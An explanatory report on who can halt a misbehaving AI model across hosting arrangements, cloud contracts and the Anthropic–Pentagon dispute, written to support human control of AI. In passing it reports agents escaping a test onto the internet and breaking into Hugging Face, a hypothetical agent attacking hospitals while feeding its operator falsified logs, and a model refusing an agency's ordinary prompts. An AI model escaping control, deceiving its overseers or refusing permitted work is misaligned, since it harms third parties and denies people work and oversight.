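# Who can halt a misbehaving AI model when its developer does not own the computers it runs on

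## The parties, the hosting arrangements and what halting a model means

Halting an AI model means stopping it, or one particular use of it, while it is running. The company that trained the model often cannot do this alone, because it does not own the computers the model runs on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spreads its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other suppliers, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. If a Claude model misbehaved, the people who understood the fault and the people who could switch off the machines might work for different firms, and a contract or a government order might determine who could act.

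### One request, from a user to a chip and back

A trained model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a usable copy and enough hardware can run it to produce answers or actions, a process called inference.

Suppose a clerk at a shipping company asks an AI assistant to chase a late invoice. The assistant is a program written by a software firm, and it doesn't contain a model. It adds the firm's standing instructions to the clerk's message and sends both to an endpoint, the network address where a model service accepts requests. It also sends an access key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. The service checks the key and the account's quota, then passes the message to one of many servers, each with a copy of the model's weights in its chips' memory. The chips convert the message into numbers and use the weights to compute an answer one fragment at a time,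 and the service sends the answer back to the clerk.

When a model answers with an instruction to email a supplier, no email is sent until the program that holds the email account acts on it. Perez (2026) bases much of his argument in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous machines, on this gap between instruction and action. The program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection will stop it whatever the model produces. An AI agent repeats this exchange many times, with the program carrying out a step, reporting the result to the model and asking for the next one. Each step needs a new request to the model, so blocking the key used for those requests cuts the agent off from further decisions, although a script it launched earlier may keep running.

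Operators start and stop servers through the control plane. *Control planes and data planes*, from AWS (Amazon's cloud business), defines this as the set of administrative interfaces for creating, changing and deleting resources, such as launching a new virtual server. The data plane does the actual work, and includes the virtual server once it is running. Cloud companies keep the two apart for reliability. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* explains that the control plane of Amazon's virtual-server service can fail completely without disturbing any server already running. This separation can also make a model harder to halt, because servers may keep answering requests after an operator has lost access to the control plane through an outage or an intruder.

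### The parties

In the clerk's case, the developer is the company that trained the model and decides which versions to release. The host owns or operates the computers. The software firm is the deployer, because it uses the model in a product, and the shipping company is the deployer's customer. The deployer is a customer of the host, the developer or both. Governments buy models and run them on their own networks. They can also order a halt, as the US Commerce Department in effect did in June 2026, when its directive on foreign users led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users.

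Rules on training models can mostly address one responsible company. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern models once they are running, argues that responsibility is divided at inference, because the organisation that trains a model is often not the one that serves it, and neither is the user. Each party can also cause different problems. A company serving a model can lie about which model it is serving, and someone who fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a special purpose) can remove the developer's safeguards.

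### Kinds of misbehaviour

When a customer uses a model to commit fraud or break into someone's network, the model may be working as its developer built it to. In such cases, a halt can be directed at the customer's account.

A faulty model version affects everyone who uses it, so blocking accounts one by one achieves little. Sometimes the fault is only that the version is wrong for the job. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix this, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

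An agent exceeds its instructions when it does something its operator did not authorise. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines this formally. When the agent's surroundings are in state *s*, the operator has authorised a set of actions *A*(*s*). A breach occurs if the agent executes an action *a* outside *A*(*s*), the action changes something an outside observer could detect, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Forbidden plans and blocked attempts do not count. Anyone who must decide on a halt can therefore use records of files, accounts and messages to settle whether a breach occurred, without guessing what the model intended. An agent can also commit a breach by being too obedient. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

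*The Missing Boundary* calls every such breach a loss of control, but most writers reserve the term for more serious cases. The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses it when human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires that the system be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes a graded scheme from the research group Apollo Research, which runs from "deviation" (harm short of national consequences) through "bounded" loss of control (severe and hard to contain, though not impossible) to "strict" (maximally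 severe and permanent).

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper on cutting the electricity to an AI system, gives the practical reason for treating loss of control separately. In cases of misuse or ordinary failure, there is an owner whom an authority can order to act, but with loss of control there may be nobody to order. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) further separates accidental incidents from adversarial ones because they call for different responses.

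In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents being tested with reduced safeguards got onto the open internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was loss of control many times over by the standard of *The Missing Boundary*, but probably not by that of the International AI Safety Report, since Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so a developer and a host could disagree about what they are dealing with while an incident is still going on.

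When a developer cannot reach its model inside a customer's network, people at the customer still control the model. The developer's inability to halt it is therefore not, by itself, a loss of control in any of these senses.

### Kinds of halt, from narrow to broad

The word "halt" covers actions of very different reach.

| Halt | What it stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Block one account | Requests under that account's keys | The same person under another account |
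| Disable a tool | One kind of action, such as running code or sending email | The model's answers and its other tools |
| Roll back a version | The faulty version, with an earlier one in its place | The faulty version on any platform that has not made the change |
| Withdraw the model | All users' access to that version, on every platform | The hardware, and any copy beyond the companies' reach |
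| Stop the servers | Everything on those machines, including unrelated work | Copies on other machines |
| Cut the network or power | Traffic to and from a site, or the computing inside it | Computing inside a disconnected site; anything on backup power |
| Destroy the weights | A later restart from that copy | Servers with the weights already in memory; all other copies |

The order is only rough. In *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out that each level of the technology allows both narrow and broad action. A network operator can block one address or disconnect many, and a hardware operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The guide recommends that whoever orders a halt look for the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will end the incident,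 then find out who controls each measure and how to reach them. If a customer is misusing a commercial model, blocking the account may be enough. Companies may have to coordinate several broad measures at once to stop an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge.

Halts can also be partial in other ways. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), which classifies responses to real incidents, distinguishes restricting the system itself, such as by removing a feature or withdrawing a model, from limiting where and when people may use it, for example in one region or one high-risk setting. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), deployers disable the affected application or contain a compromised connection, while AI providers isolate endpoints, revoke access, return to a known safe version or restrict what agents can do.

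How hard it is to halt a model depends mostly on how many places it is running in. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that cutting a model off locally is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that doing so worldwide would be almost impossible. Colgan and colleagues explain in their ladder of responses that a shutdown by the developer fails if copies are already running on infrastructure the developer does not control. A halt need not destroy the model, since *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* counts an incident as contained once the system can no longer operate freely, even if it survives somewhere in a confined state. Destroying the weights is rarely urgent, because it does not stop a server that has already loaded them and it removes something investigators may want to study.

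### Ability, right and knowledge

To halt a model, a party needs the technical ability, the legal right and the knowledge that something is wrong. This test shortens Perez's framework, which covers what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies the interruption and whose knowledge counts. The last two are combined here under knowledge. A company that trains, runs and monitors its own model has all three, but they can be divided among several parties when control is split.

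The Pentagon's use of Claude is the best-documented case. Anthropic's contract terms for that work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them by technical means nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made the same point to a federal appeals court in April 2026, denying that it had any visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed its technology. The government at first argued in court that Anthropic kept backdoor access, but later retreated from the claim.

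Colgan and colleagues describe a harder, hypothetical case in which no single company is in a position to halt a misbehaving agent. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model's weights, fine-tunes them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm falsified logs. The developer probably understands the underlying model best, but the licence gives it no operational control. The firm has the ability and the right to stop the agent, but its monitoring shows nothing wrong. The data-centre operator could stop the machines, but it has no obvious reason to suspect this customer and may be unsure whether it is allowed to act.

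Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. That figure may be too high, since a database of harms will tend to miss cases in which somebody intervened in time. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked someone with clear legal authority, whereas cases involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical capacity. This difference is more useful than the overall figure because it suggests that better contracts alone will not be enough for agents.

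A party that passes the test may still not act. Perez describes a man caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, though any of them could have pressed it and was entitled to. Companies have more reason to hesitate, because a shutdown loses them money and customers. Vermeer thinks the incentives discourage using a kill switch even where one is easy to build.

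### Five hosting arrangements

Where ability, right and knowledge end up depends first on how the model is hosted. Five arrangements cover most cases:

- In the *developer-run on rented servers* arrangement, the developer operates its own model service on machines that belong to a host.
- In a *managed model service*, the host runs the developer's model and sells access to it, as AWS does with Amazon Bedrock, where it keeps each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.
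- In a *developer-run service sold through a cloud*, the developer runs the model while the cloud company handles sign-in, access control and billing, which is how AWS describes its Claude Platform on AWS.
- In an *isolated government deployment*, the model runs inside a government's closed systems, such as the classified US networks that Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, lists among the places where Claude is at work.
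- With *open weights*, the developer publishes the file itself and anyone with suitable hardware can be the host, so that controls which depend on a commercial platform lose much of their force.

Anthropic's models reach users through at least four of these arrangements at once. An order to "turn off Claude" would have to go to several companies and at least one government department, each with different controls.

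## Finding out who can operate each control

An order to halt a model has to reach someone who has technical control of a stopping mechanism and can carry out the order. Feldgoise and colleagues call this party the intervention owner. They group the mechanisms into intervention levels, which range from chips and buildings to the software and networks through which an AI system acts. Each level has one or more owners, who need not be the developer.

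In their example, a malicious person is using a commercial model. Any of four controls might stop the misuse: filtering the person's network address, restricting access to the model's API (the interface through which programs send it requests), blocking the harness (the program that turns the model's answers into actions), or disconnecting chips. On a managed model service, the host could probably do all of these except block the harness, which might belong to a software company that neither the host nor the developer has dealt with.

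An inventory of controls needs a separate entry for each control in each place the model runs. As well as the company's name, each entry should give the job role that holds the credential, a way to reach the person in that role at any hour, and the evidence that would show the control had worked. Feldgoise and colleagues include how to check that a control worked among the questions that an order may have to answer, along with where the incident is coming from. If a host blocks an account but only the deployer can see whether its agent has stopped, the inventory also needs a contact at the deployer.

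In the first hour of an incident, a company will mostly want to revoke access, change or roll back the model version, or stop the servers. It will also want the logs, because without them it is hard to know what to halt.

### A developer on rented servers

A developer that runs its own service on rented machines can operate nearly every control. It issues the access keys, decides which model versions to offer, starts and stops servers through the host's control plane, and keeps whatever records of prompts and answers it chooses. A deployer can cancel its own keys or shut down its own program. It can also roll back to an older version by naming that version in its requests, if the developer still offers it.

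The host's controls are much less precise. It can close the developer's cloud account, which locks the developer out of the control plane, or switch off machines, network links or power. The host may be unable to tell a faulty model from a healthy one doing similar work on the same kind of chip, so it will often have to stop both. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes more precise tools for data centres, including kill switches on chips, limits on the links between them, and ways of classifying what a machine is working on. An inventory should list such a tool only after the host has shown that it has one.

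A service that its developer spreads across several hosts is even harder for those hosts to stop, because each can switch off only the part it runs.

### Managed services

On Amazon Bedrock, the host, AWS, holds most of these controls instead of the developer. AWS runs each developer's models from a dedicated deployment account, an isolated set of cloud resources with its own credentials, which the developer cannot access. Customers' requests reach the models over AWS's own network.

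The design has changed slightly. A contributor to AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, quoted older documentation in which developers uploaded their models to an "escrow account". Bedrock's inference account could call the models there, but the escrow account had no permission to access Bedrock, and developers saw neither logs nor prompts. A developer that could upload to the escrow account might conceivably have been able to delete from it too, but under the current description developers have no access to the account that holds their models.

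AWS presents this separation as data protection for customers, but it also means that Anthropic's engineers cannot act directly on a Claude model on Bedrock. If they found a dangerous fault in one, they would have to ask AWS to withdraw it. AWS checks customers' credentials, sets their quotas and can suspend their access. It may have to use these controls with limited knowledge of what customers are doing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" model, which keeps AWS staff away from customers' data, with some exceptions for detecting abuse.

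IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's models on Bedrock also run on Bedrock's own infrastructure and that AWS does not share prompts with the models' developers. According to AWS's *GPT-5.5*, that model went on sale on Bedrock on 1 June 2026 and will reach its end of life no sooner than 1 June 2027. The end-of-life date is for planned retirement, so whoever compiles the inventory has to ask AWS separately who could take the model down before then, including outside working hours.

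Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models itself, as "Azure Direct Models", in its own Azure environment, where they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates. OpenAI cannot see the prompts, and Microsoft employees review any suspicious patterns that need human review. If OpenAI shut down every server behind ChatGPT, the GPT models on Azure would presumably keep working. Microsoft also provides the hosting and the endpoint for other companies' models that it sells as serverless deployments, in which the customer pays for access to a model without managing any machines.

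Google Cloud sells Claude in two forms, and Google operates one of them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google controls that service's quotas, data handling and retirement dates, and the dates can differ from Anthropic's own. The lists of available models are consistent with this. The Google-managed service still offers Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, all marked as deprecated, while the services that Anthropic runs through AWS and Microsoft list none of them. A version that a developer has retired from its own platform may therefore still be available on a host's.

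### Developer-run services sold through a cloud

When Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, AWS customers could use it through Amazon Bedrock or Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Customers sign in through AWS and get an AWS bill either way, but the parties that could halt the model differ. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS operates the whole system on Bedrock, while Anthropic operates it on Claude Platform.

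A request to Claude Platform goes first to an AWS gateway. The gateway obtains a signed token that verifies the caller's identity and forwards it to Anthropic, which runs the model. AWS could therefore refuse the request at the gateway, and Anthropic could refuse it after that. The customer creates and manages its keys in AWS's console and uses AWS's permission system to decide which of its staff and programs may call the model. Anthropic sets the rate limits and, as the operator, controls the model versions.

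It is less clear who owns the machines. When the product launched in May 2026, AWS (2026) told customers that their data would leave AWS's security boundary. Anthropic now runs the models on AWS infrastructure, but it may use machines elsewhere for workspaces (compartments for separate projects) created before 18 September 2026. A customer with one old workspace and one new one could depend on two different hosts for the same model, and AWS might be able to stop the servers for only one of the workspaces.

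Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two options for using Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's model catalogue: "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic operates the service in both, so the labels show only whose infrastructure runs the model. Under the Azure option, Microsoft's infrastructure receives the requests and runs the model on its chips (Tech Wire Asia, 2026), but Microsoft's documentation still calls Anthropic the "independent data processor" for prompts and outputs (InfoQ, 2026). The most capable Claude models, Fable and Mythos, are available only as "Hosted on Anthropic", so Microsoft may have no servers of its own to stop, though it could presumably refuse requests at its endpoint.

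Microsoft sells both GPT and Claude models through Foundry. It runs the GPT models without OpenAI, but Anthropic runs the Claude models itself. An operator whose plan is to call Microsoft would therefore reach the company running the model if it were a GPT model, but only a reseller if it were Claude.

The second form of Claude that Google Cloud sells is "Anthropic managed". Customers sign in and pay through Google, and according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, the models run on Google's cloud.

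A deployer can usually work out which product it has from its own settings or code:

| Product | Who operates the model | Whose machines | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | "bedrock" in the endpoint's address |
| GPT on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Model listed in the Bedrock catalogue |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS; possibly others for older workspaces | "aws-external-anthropic" in the endpoint's address |
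| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft | Hosting label in the deployment's version setting |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's own or rented | Hosting label in the deployment's version setting |
| GPT in Foundry | Microsoft | Microsoft | "Azure Direct Model" designation |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Code that creates an "AnthropicVertex" client |
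| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google | Code that creates an "AnthropicGoogleCloud" client |

Each entry in an inventory needs a date, because these arrangements change. To use certain models on Bedrock, customers had to accept a setting that let AWS share their prompts with the model's developer. AWS's *Data retention* now describes that setting as legacy, and AWS reviews the prompts itself. A halt plan that still relied on the developer to read those prompts would be out of date.

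### Controls that do less than their names suggest

Finding the right owner doesn't guarantee that the control will work as expected. Claude Platform on AWS has separate permissions for live requests and for batches, which are large jobs queued for later. Anthropic gives an example policy that blocks batches and allows live requests. An administrator who, in a hurry, denied only live requests would still allow batches.

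Spending limits are a poor way to stop a model because recorded spending can lag behind actual use by about two hours. Time-limited keys can last up to twelve hours. A key's creator must have permission to call the model, so removing that permission should cut off access sooner than waiting for the key to expire.

On Claude Platform on AWS, an agent session that Anthropic hosts can run for six hours without user input before it needs fresh authentication. Anthropic's direct service has no such limit. Anyone who revokes a user's login should check whether that user's agents are still running and, if so, end their sessions separately.

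A deployer's backup arrangements can undo a halt. Claude Platform on AWS has its own pool of computing capacity, separate from Bedrock's and from Anthropic's direct service, and Anthropic tells customers that they can switch between platforms if one fails. This protects against outages, but the deployer's software may not be able to distinguish an outage from a deliberate halt. If AWS blocked a Claude version on Bedrock, that software could restart an agent on another platform moments later.

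Routing between regions causes a similar problem. Google's global endpoint for Claude sends each request to any region with spare capacity, so an operator who stopped the servers in one region might only move the work to another. The operator can see this happen, but failover between companies may be visible only to the deployer, which is a good reason to include every deployer's backup routes in the inventory.

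Logs also have gaps. Amazon's audit service, CloudTrail, can record every request to Claude Platform on AWS, but it records inference requests only if the customer turns that on and pays for it. Anthropic's console shows an administrator when each request arrived and which model answered it, but not the prompt or the answer. Google Cloud offers 30-day logging of Claude prompts and answers, but the customer has to enable it.

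Each response from Claude Platform on AWS carries two identification numbers, one for AWS's support staff and one for Anthropic's. Responses from Foundry also carry two. A deployer that saves only one will have trouble getting both companies to look at the same event.

### Isolated government deployments

The best public evidence on who controls a model inside a government network comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. On 2 March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memorandum that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He added that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could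 contain hidden biases or backdoors. The next day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from supplying the Pentagon's national-security systems.

Anthropic replied that its role ended when it handed a model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the model after that. A deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it the way a software company patches a program. It has to train a new model and supply it as a complete replacement. The cloud provider and the Pentagon both test a new Claude model before it goes into use, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. An update designed to disable Claude would have to pass those tests.

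In its order of 27 August 2026 ruling the designation unlawful, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access. The government's record did not describe, even in outline, a technical means by which Anthropic could disable a deployed model. The court's finding on access deserves more weight than a company's account of its own product, because the government controlled the systems and had a strong interest in contesting that account. Still, the finding rests on what the parties submitted, not on a technical inspection.

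It also concerns access after delivery, but a fault or hidden behaviour could be in the weights from the start and appear without Anthropic having any access. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

Anthropic had brought a second case in Washington, because the Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court there upheld the designation challenged in that case, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The vote was two to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to treat the continued integration of Claude into its systems as a national-security risk.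 Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. The appeals ruling does not by itself contradict the California court's finding on access, because a supplier can pose a risk without having a remote switch, for example through the next model it delivers.

The government's own conduct showed that agencies could cut off their access to Anthropic's models. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked access to Claude. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it provides to other agencies, and the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks. By the end of the following week, the Treasury no longer had Anthropic models in its systems. The Pentagon allowed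 180 days for removal, which suggests that an organisation may be able to stop a model long before it can manage without it.

The developer's lack of access protects a military customer. A commander does not want a supplier to be able to switch off a system during an operation, and an intruder who broke into the supplier could also use a remote switch to do so.

The same arrangement prevents the people who know the model best from stopping it in an emergency. Suppose Anthropic was testing a commercial model and found a dangerous fault that Claude Gov probably shared. Anthropic could warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, which would have to be tested before anyone could use it. But Anthropic could not check whether the fault had already appeared in the Pentagon's systems, or stop the model while the Pentagon decided what to do.

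The disagreement is over whether to worry more about interference by the supplier or about a fault that the customer misses or refuses to act on. Giving the government the switch and the developer a reliable way to report faults would solve much of the second problem without creating the first. It would not help if the government received a warning and chose to keep using the model.

### Open weights

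Once somebody has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot shut down that copy. It can take down the official download, publish a warning or a corrected version, and ask hosts to stop serving the old one. But it cannot delete copies on other people's machines or make their owners install the correction, and it may not know who has copies.

A host can still halt an open-weight model on its own service. AWS's *OpenAI* lists OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the Bedrock catalogue, and a customer who uses it there depends on AWS just as a GPT-5.5 customer does. But if AWS withdrew both models, the gpt-oss customer could download the weights and run them on other hardware. An inventory for an open-weight model therefore has to start from the machines running it, and it will probably be incomplete.

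The table below shows who can normally operate each control in the five arrangements. A contract or a customer's settings can change individual entries.

| Arrangement | Revoke access | Change or roll back the model | Stop the servers | Read prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-run on rented servers | Developer; deployer for its own keys | Developer | Developer through the control plane; host by closing the account or cutting power | Developer; deployer for its own traffic |
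| Managed model service | Host; deployer for its own users | Host, at the developer's request or on its own decision | Host | Deployer; host in limited cases |
| Developer-run service sold through a cloud | Developer; cloud company at its gateway; deployer for its own users | Developer | Developer; cloud company where it owns the machines | Developer, within its retention rules; deployer for its own traffic |
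| Isolated government deployment | Government | Government, once it and the cloud provider have tested the developer's new model | Government, or the contractor or cloud provider that runs the system for it | Government |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy; owner of the machines | Whoever runs the copy |

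## What the contracts let each party stop

A company that can operate a control may have promised not to use it. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent on leased machines breaks into hospitals. The data-centre operator could switch the agent off but may be unsure whether it is allowed to. That depends on its contract with the customer, and the answer would differ under each of three publicly available contracts.

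### Suspending a customer

The first clause to check in an emergency is the suspension clause, which covers cutting off a customer without ending the contract. Under its standard terms, the AWS Customer Agreement, last updated on 1 June, AWS (2026) may suspend a customer or one of the customer's users as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably determines that their use poses a security risk to its services or to "any third party". The hospitals are third parties, so AWS could stop the agent at once. It could also act because the agent's activity might expose AWS or someone else to legal liability. AWS doesn't have to wait for the customer to fix the problem, and it can suspend some services and leave others running. It suspended the social network Parler in 2021.

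CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, gave up most of this freedom in its contract with OpenAI. The two chief executives signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI in May 2025, and CoreWeave later filed it with the US securities regulator. CoreWeave may not suspend OpenAI's service except in a few listed cases:

- a court or law-enforcement order that expressly requires it
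- a legally binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave
- an outage that both companies have agreed to
- an event beyond CoreWeave's control, such as a natural disaster
- unpaid bills that OpenAI doesn't dispute
- a request from OpenAI itself.

The list does not include danger to outsiders. If the agent in the hospital case were running under this contract, CoreWeave might be able to see its own machines sending attack traffic to a hospital and still have no clear right to stop them until OpenAI asked it to or an authority ordered it to.

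Most hosting contracts include an acceptable use policy, a set of rules on what customers may do with the service, and breaking the rules usually gives the host a reason to act. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave has such a policy. CoreWeave can cut off OpenAI's service over an unpaid bill, but the contract expressly denies it the right to terminate if OpenAI or its users break the policy or use the service unlawfully. CoreWeave's only remedy in those cases is an indemnity, a promise by OpenAI to cover claims that other people bring against CoreWeave.

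CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta leaves CoreWeave more power. It can limit or suspend Meta's use "in CoreWeave's sole discretion" for emergency maintenance or to protect its own or its suppliers' systems. This would let CoreWeave stop an agent that had tampered with its servers while attacking hospitals, but might not let it stop one that attacked hospitals while running normally on those servers.

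| What the host may do | AWS standard terms | CoreWeave with OpenAI | CoreWeave with Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend because of a security risk to outsiders | Yes, immediately on notice | No | Only if its own or its suppliers' systems are also at risk |
| Act on a breach of the acceptable use policy | Suspend if the breach is material | Claim money only | Terminate if the breach is material and Meta fails to fix it |
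| Suspend over unpaid bills | Yes | Yes, after notice and time to pay | Yes |
| Act on a government request that has no legal force | Terminate immediately | No | No |

OpenAI had good reasons to want these limits. A mistaken suspension could take a service away from a great many people, and a host that cannot read prompts would have little evidence to base the decision on. But the limits are a disadvantage when the developer has failed to notice the problem, or has noticed it and doesn't want to stop the model.

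Anthropic also rents capacity from CoreWeave, under a multiyear deal that Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) valued in the billions of dollars. The OpenAI and Meta contracts differ so much that neither is a reliable guide to Anthropic's. Google Cloud and Microsoft also have their own terms for the models sold through them, so a right to suspend on AWS is not evidence of the same right elsewhere.

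Anyone reading such a contract should also check which document prevails if two conflict. Under CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, the order form for a particular purchase prevails over the exhibits, which prevail over the main agreement, so an order form could restore a right that the main agreement removes. At AWS, the terms for individual services override the Customer Agreement. AWS can also change that agreement by posting a new version, so a halt plan needs to include a dated copy.

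### Ending a contract or removing a model

Terminating a contract is usually too slow a way to halt a misbehaving model. AWS can end a customer's agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can end the agreement immediately if it has grounds to suspend the customer and the problem cannot be remedied, but those grounds would already have let it suspend the customer.

Under the OpenAI contract, CoreWeave has to give notice of a material breach and allow OpenAI time to fix it. Even after termination, CoreWeave normally has to keep the service running for a transition period, so ending the contract would not usually stop a misbehaving model right away. The companies removed the lengths of both periods from the public copy.

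The host of a managed model service may want to remove one developer's model without closing anyone's account. AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function that a customer is using. Removing a Claude version from Amazon Bedrock could fall under this promise, although the agreement doesn't mention models. AWS need give only as much notice as is reasonably practicable if it has to deal with an emergency, a risk of harm to AWS or its services, an intellectual property dispute or a legal requirement. A dangerous fault in a model would probably count as an emergency, so AWS could remove the model the same day.

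That clause protects AWS against complaints from deployers. The agreement between AWS and Anthropic determines whether Anthropic can make AWS remove a Claude model, and how fast, so a deployer cannot find this out from its own contract.

Developers' contracts also let them change or withdraw models. In a 2025 copy of its services agreement, OpenAI agrees to notify a customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement on 30 days' notice. The clause gives the customer no right to keep the older version.

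### Finding out about a problem and warning others

A right to suspend is of little use to a host that is not allowed to check for misbehavior. AWS agrees not to access or use customers' content except to provide or maintain its services, or to comply with the law. CoreWeave's promise to OpenAI is stricter. CoreWeave may look at OpenAI's data only when the law or an authority requires it, and the usage statistics it collects must not reveal that data. It has "no obligation (or right)" to check the data for material subject to particular legal requirements. The Meta contract has a similar sentence without the words "(or right)".

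The contract lets OpenAI probe CoreWeave's systems for security weaknesses, provided that it hands over the results, but gives CoreWeave no matching right to test the models that OpenAI runs.

A contract that permits a developer to see data also doesn't prove that the developer can see it. ConductAtlas' *Third-Party Model Provider Data Sharing*, an automated record of changes to companies' terms, quotes a Bedrock clause from May 2026 under which a model's developer might process customers' prompts and answers. AWS's technical documentation describes a system in which developers cannot reach them. Anyone listing the controls should rely on the technical documentation for what developers can reach now and on the contract for what might change.

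The duties to report an incident are narrow. OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to tell CoreWeave within 72 hours about a security incident affecting CoreWeave, and CoreWeave must tell OpenAI about one "without undue delay". But the contract defines a security incident as the loss or exposure of a party's confidential information, or unauthorised access to certain subcontractors' facilities. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If its agents used rented CoreWeave machines to break into another company in much the same way, but exposed none of CoreWeave's confidential information, this clause would not require OpenAI to tell CoreWeave.

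Confidentiality clauses can discourage a company from warning others about a dangerous model. In CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, confidential information includes what one company learns by observing the other, if it ought to recognise the information as confidential. CoreWeave may share it with staff and contractors who need it, and may disclose it when the law requires, but the contract has no general exception for preventing harm. A CoreWeave engineer who warned another of OpenAI's hosts about a dangerous model might therefore put CoreWeave in breach, and the contract does not cap damages for such a breach.

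Meta's contract is more explicit about disclosure to outsiders. CoreWeave needs Meta's written approval to tell regulators or the people affected about a security incident, unless the law requires disclosure. Another clause lets CoreWeave give information to a government body to investigate credible risks to its own network, with notice to Meta where the law allows. A host that might need both clauses should get legal advice on how they fit together before an incident.

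### The Colossus 1 lease

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, then posted on X that SpaceX could take its machines back if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026) and presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm.

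It is unclear whether the contract includes this condition. Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026) that the press release did not mention it. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it did not have to file the agreements because they were ordinary business contracts. The investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors compared the two companies' filings on the deal in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). The passages it quotes cover price, length and notice, and none mentions harm.

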